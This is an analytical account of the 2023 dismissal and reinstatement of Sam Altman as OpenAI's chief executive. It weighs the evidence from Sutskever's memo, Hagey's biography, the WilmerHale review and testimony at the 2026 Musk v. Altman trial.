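Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever testified that he fully believed what she told him and did not check it with the other people involved. One section concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of OpenAI's main model, had to go before the internal board that reviewed models for safety. Murati had told Sutskever that Altman misrepresented the opinion of Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, but Sutskever never asked Kwon about it. In the memo he suggested that the directors talk to several other colleagues, but he did not know whether anyone had.

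He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but he did not withdraw the accusations. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no. Even so, a board preparing to dismiss a chief executive for dishonesty should have spoken to Kwon, which would have taken one phone call.

In the memo, Sutskever also wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for "similar behaviors", including creating chaos and pitting people against each other. He got this from Murati, who got it from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, and he did not check it with Lightcap. The outside directors had therefore heard a version of the Y Combinator story before they dismissed Altman and before the Washington Post published it. The story had passed through at least three people by the time it reached them, and directors who believed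 it would have found the new accusations easier to believe.

### What "The Optimist" changed

W. W. Norton published Hagey's biography, *The Optimist: Sam Altman, OpenAI, and the Race to Invent the Future*, in May 2025. It covers Altman's life from childhood and draws on hundreds of interviews, according to the Washington Free Beacon. Altman objected that a biography was "a decade or two premature" and that it gave one man credit for the work of many. The Journal had printed an excerpt about the dismissal on 28 March, under the headline "The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI".

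Hagey's account differs from the Journal's December 2023 article mainly in Murati's role. The article presented Sutskever as the chief accuser, whereas Hagey described both Sutskever and Murati collecting evidence for months. The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts* points out that this contradicts Murati's earlier claim that she had no part in the removal.

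Hagey also gave an example of the quarrel over directors speaking to staff without Altman's knowledge. A chief executive can have decent reasons for wanting to know about such contacts, since directors who hear only from unhappy staff may get a distorted picture. But according to Hagey, when Murati criticised Altman's management to his face, he brought Diane Yoon, the head of human resources, to their one-to-one meetings for weeks, until Murati told him she would not take her criticisms to the board. Sutskever's memo had a section on this titled "Subtle Retaliation", but he had not spoken to Yoon, who could have said whether the meetings felt like retaliation or an ordinary precaution between two people who had fallen out.

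Other incidents in the excerpt are easier to verify than a clash of personalities. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of it, lists three:

- In the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner later found that it had approved one.
- Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the board.
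- Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, which the directors had believed belonged to OpenAI. He said that he did not benefit from it.

The committee's records should show whether it approved the enhancements. Altman may have made an honest mistake about the approval. He may also be right that the fund earned him nothing, but the directors still needed to know who owned it, because they had a duty to watch for conflicts between his interests and OpenAI's.

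Hagey also gave more detail about the attempt to remove Toner from the board. In her account, as summarised by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #12*, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to go, though McCauley had said no such thing. Earlier reports had not named the person Altman spoke to. Sutskever did not confirm this account when asked about Toner's removal in his deposition. He recalled discussing the removal with Altman but not the specifics, and said that he had himself supported it at one point. He considered Toner's article, which criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic, close to "obviously inappropriate".

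Commentators on the excerpt disagreed about the part AI safety played in Altman's dismissal. The excerpt opens with a dinner at which Peter Thiel warned Altman about safety advocates inside OpenAI, and The Decoder took the new reporting as further evidence that safety concerns were central to the dismissal. thezvi called that a false story spread by Altman's allies, and argued that the board acted on ordinary misconduct by a chief executive. thezvi's reading fits the listed incidents better. Several of them involve safety reviews, but the complaint in each is that Altman misinformed people about a review, and none depends on the model having been dangerous.

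Lawyers also asked Sutskever about two of Hagey's sentences. He confirmed that he had been waiting for the board to change, but said he had expected employees not to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal, rather than to cheer it as she had written. Sutskever had not spoken to Hagey for the article and did not know who had.

### What Altman's friends did

Altman credits his return mostly to Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, and Ron Conway, a veteran investor and early backer of Airbnb. In a January 2025 blog post quoted in *Sam Altman says Airbnb's CEO and a 'legendary' VC saved OpenAI* (Rogelberg, 2025), he wrote that the two had worked around the clock for days and had stopped him from making several mistakes. He was "reasonably confident" that OpenAI would have fallen apart without them.

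One of those mistakes was probably giving up on OpenAI. Altman first thought of starting another AI company with Greg Brockman, but Chesky and Conway helped talk him out of it. Chesky told him to "fight back at least a little more". Chesky was also a friend of Emmett Shear, whom the board made interim chief executive two days after the dismissal, and he helped arrange talks between Shear, Altman and OpenAI. According to the New Yorker, Chesky also gave a journalist damaging information about the board. He owed Altman something, because Altman had mentored him at Y Combinator in 2009.

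The new company remained useful as a threat. Brockman told Farnam Street that he and others designed a backup company, "Phoenix", at Altman's house the morning after the dismissal. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and a partner at Sequoia, which had backed Loopt, showed interest in funding whatever Altman did next. Their interest made it more believable that Altman could leave and take people with him. There is little sign that Khosla otherwise affected the outcome.

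Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer, but it had no seat on the board, and its executives learned of the dismissal about a minute before the public did. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, mediated in the talks over the weekend. When those failed, he hired Altman and Brockman to run a new research team at Microsoft, and the company offered jobs to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

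Altman's thanks to Chesky and Conway appear sincere, but they are weak evidence of why he was reinstated. The two men mainly influenced Altman. They kept him trying to return, which mattered because the board could not have reinstated someone who had moved on, but they had no power to make the directors give in.

### Why the board gave in

On 20 November about 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Microsoft's offer meant they could give up their salaries with other jobs available, so the directors faced the prospect of controlling a company with almost no staff. Nadella therefore did more than Altman's other friends to bring him back, but only because so many employees were prepared to accept his offer.

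The signatories had financial reasons to sign. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $90 billion. TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit* quotes Hagey as saying that they were "looking at millions of dollars each" and thought their shares would be worthless without Altman, who handled investor relationships. Toner has said that some also feared retaliation if they did not support him. The signatories may still have liked working for Altman and disbelieved the accusations, but their signatures are poor evidence about his honesty, particularly as the board had not told them what he was supposed to have done.

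The board's silence contributed to its defeat. Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, or the executives would quit. According to Hagey's excerpt, the directors said little because so much of their evidence came from Murati and they wanted to protect her. As thezvi observes, that does not explain why they couldn't tell Murati herself. They could also have cited the missing safety approvals, which Toner had discovered on her own.

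Those meetings went badly. Sutskever recalled in his testimony that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, Toner answered that this could be consistent with its mission. Her answer had some logic, since the nonprofit existed to make AI benefit humanity and had no duty to keep a particular company alive, but it was a disastrous thing to tell people who had spent years building one. Sutskever also testified that the directors briefly discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He was very unhappy about the idea, while the other directors were much more open to it. He then signed the staff letter himself.

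thezvi argues that OpenAI could easily have carried on under somebody else if Altman had not threatened to destroy it. That may have been true if the board had prepared the dismissal properly and explained it. By the Monday, with the staff in revolt and Microsoft hiring, it was probably too late.

Hagey thought the episode exposed a flaw in OpenAI's structure. She told the podcast Keen On America on 6 May 2025 that a profit-seeking company underneath a nonprofit "doesn't hold", because the two will eventually collide. The nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking the investors, but the company relied on the chief executive to raise money. OpenAI had announced the day before that the nonprofit would stay in control, and Hagey thought the danger remained. She also said Microsoft had "absolutely no role to play" in the dismissal beyond cajoling and offering Altman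 a job. This fairly describes Microsoft's legal rights but understates how much the job offers achieved.

### The WilmerHale review

Altman returned on the condition that there would be an inquiry. On 8 December 2023, a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They examined the events around the dismissal, the management problems that people had reported to the old board, and other management problems they came across. OpenAI announced the result in March 2024 and published a summary of a few paragraphs, which does not mention Loopt or Y Combinator.

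WilmerHale found that the old board had lost trust in Altman and had acted within its "broad discretion" in dismissing him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". According to the firm, the decision did not stem from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had rushed, held no full inquiry and given Altman no chance to answer their concerns. Sutskever later agreed that the board had rushed, which he blamed on its inexperience.

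Altman's supporters treated the finding as vindication, and he rejoined the board. But the finding leaves open whether he misled anyone, because very little conduct *obliges* a board to dismiss a chief executive. WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's public statement, which had called him "not consistently candid", accurately described its decision and reasons. That confirms what the directors believed without settling whether they were right. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) quotes the new chairman, Bret Taylor, as saying that the review found the old board had "acted in good faith".

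OpenAI did not publish anything longer, so outsiders cannot see which accusations the lawyers tested or what they concluded about each. The committee that read the findings had to decide whether to keep Altman, and it could reasonably have kept him even if some of the accusations were true.

### Musk v. Altman

More of the evidence came out in a lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying that mission. He wanted Altman removed and $150 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm. His lawyers had an obvious interest in making Altman look untrustworthy, and they spent much of the trial, held in Oakland in April and May 2026, on Altman's dismissal.

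Murati's testimony, which the court heard on video on 6 May, was the most valuable because she was describing her own conversations. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (2026) reports that she also testified about the disputed safety review, saying Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip it. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. Sutskever had passed on the same accusation in his memo without checking it.

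Yet Murati had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, and she had pressed the directors for a better justification for firing him. She said OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". So at least one person supported his return while believing he had deceived her. By the time of the trial she ran a competing AI company, which gives her some reason to be hard on him, but her criticisms match what she told colleagues in 2023.

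Zilis, the former director, supported another of Hagey's points when she testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT without telling it. Zilis works for Musk and is the mother of four of his children, so her evidence needs more support than Murati's.

Toner, also on video, said the decision had "no one single cause". *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, and that the process started when Sutskever confided in her. Sutskever appeared in person on 11 May and confirmed that he had written the memo. He said he had signed the staff letter to try to save the company from destruction, so his change of sides was not a retraction. He still holds a financial interest in OpenAI, and in his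 deposition he said the company was probably paying his legal fees. Both would give him a motive to go easy on Altman, which makes his confirmation more persuasive.

Altman took the stand the next day. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that the first question of his cross-examination was whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," he replied. He rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. He had conceded a little more in his blog post of the previous year, which called the whole affair a failure of governance "by well-meaning people, myself included", but did not admit to misleading anyone.

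On 18 May 2026 the jury found for Altman and OpenAI because Musk had brought his claims too late. The jurors did not decide whether Altman was honest. Even a ruling on the substance of the case would have concerned OpenAI's obligations as a charity, and would not have required the jury to decide whether Altman lied to Murati about a safety review.
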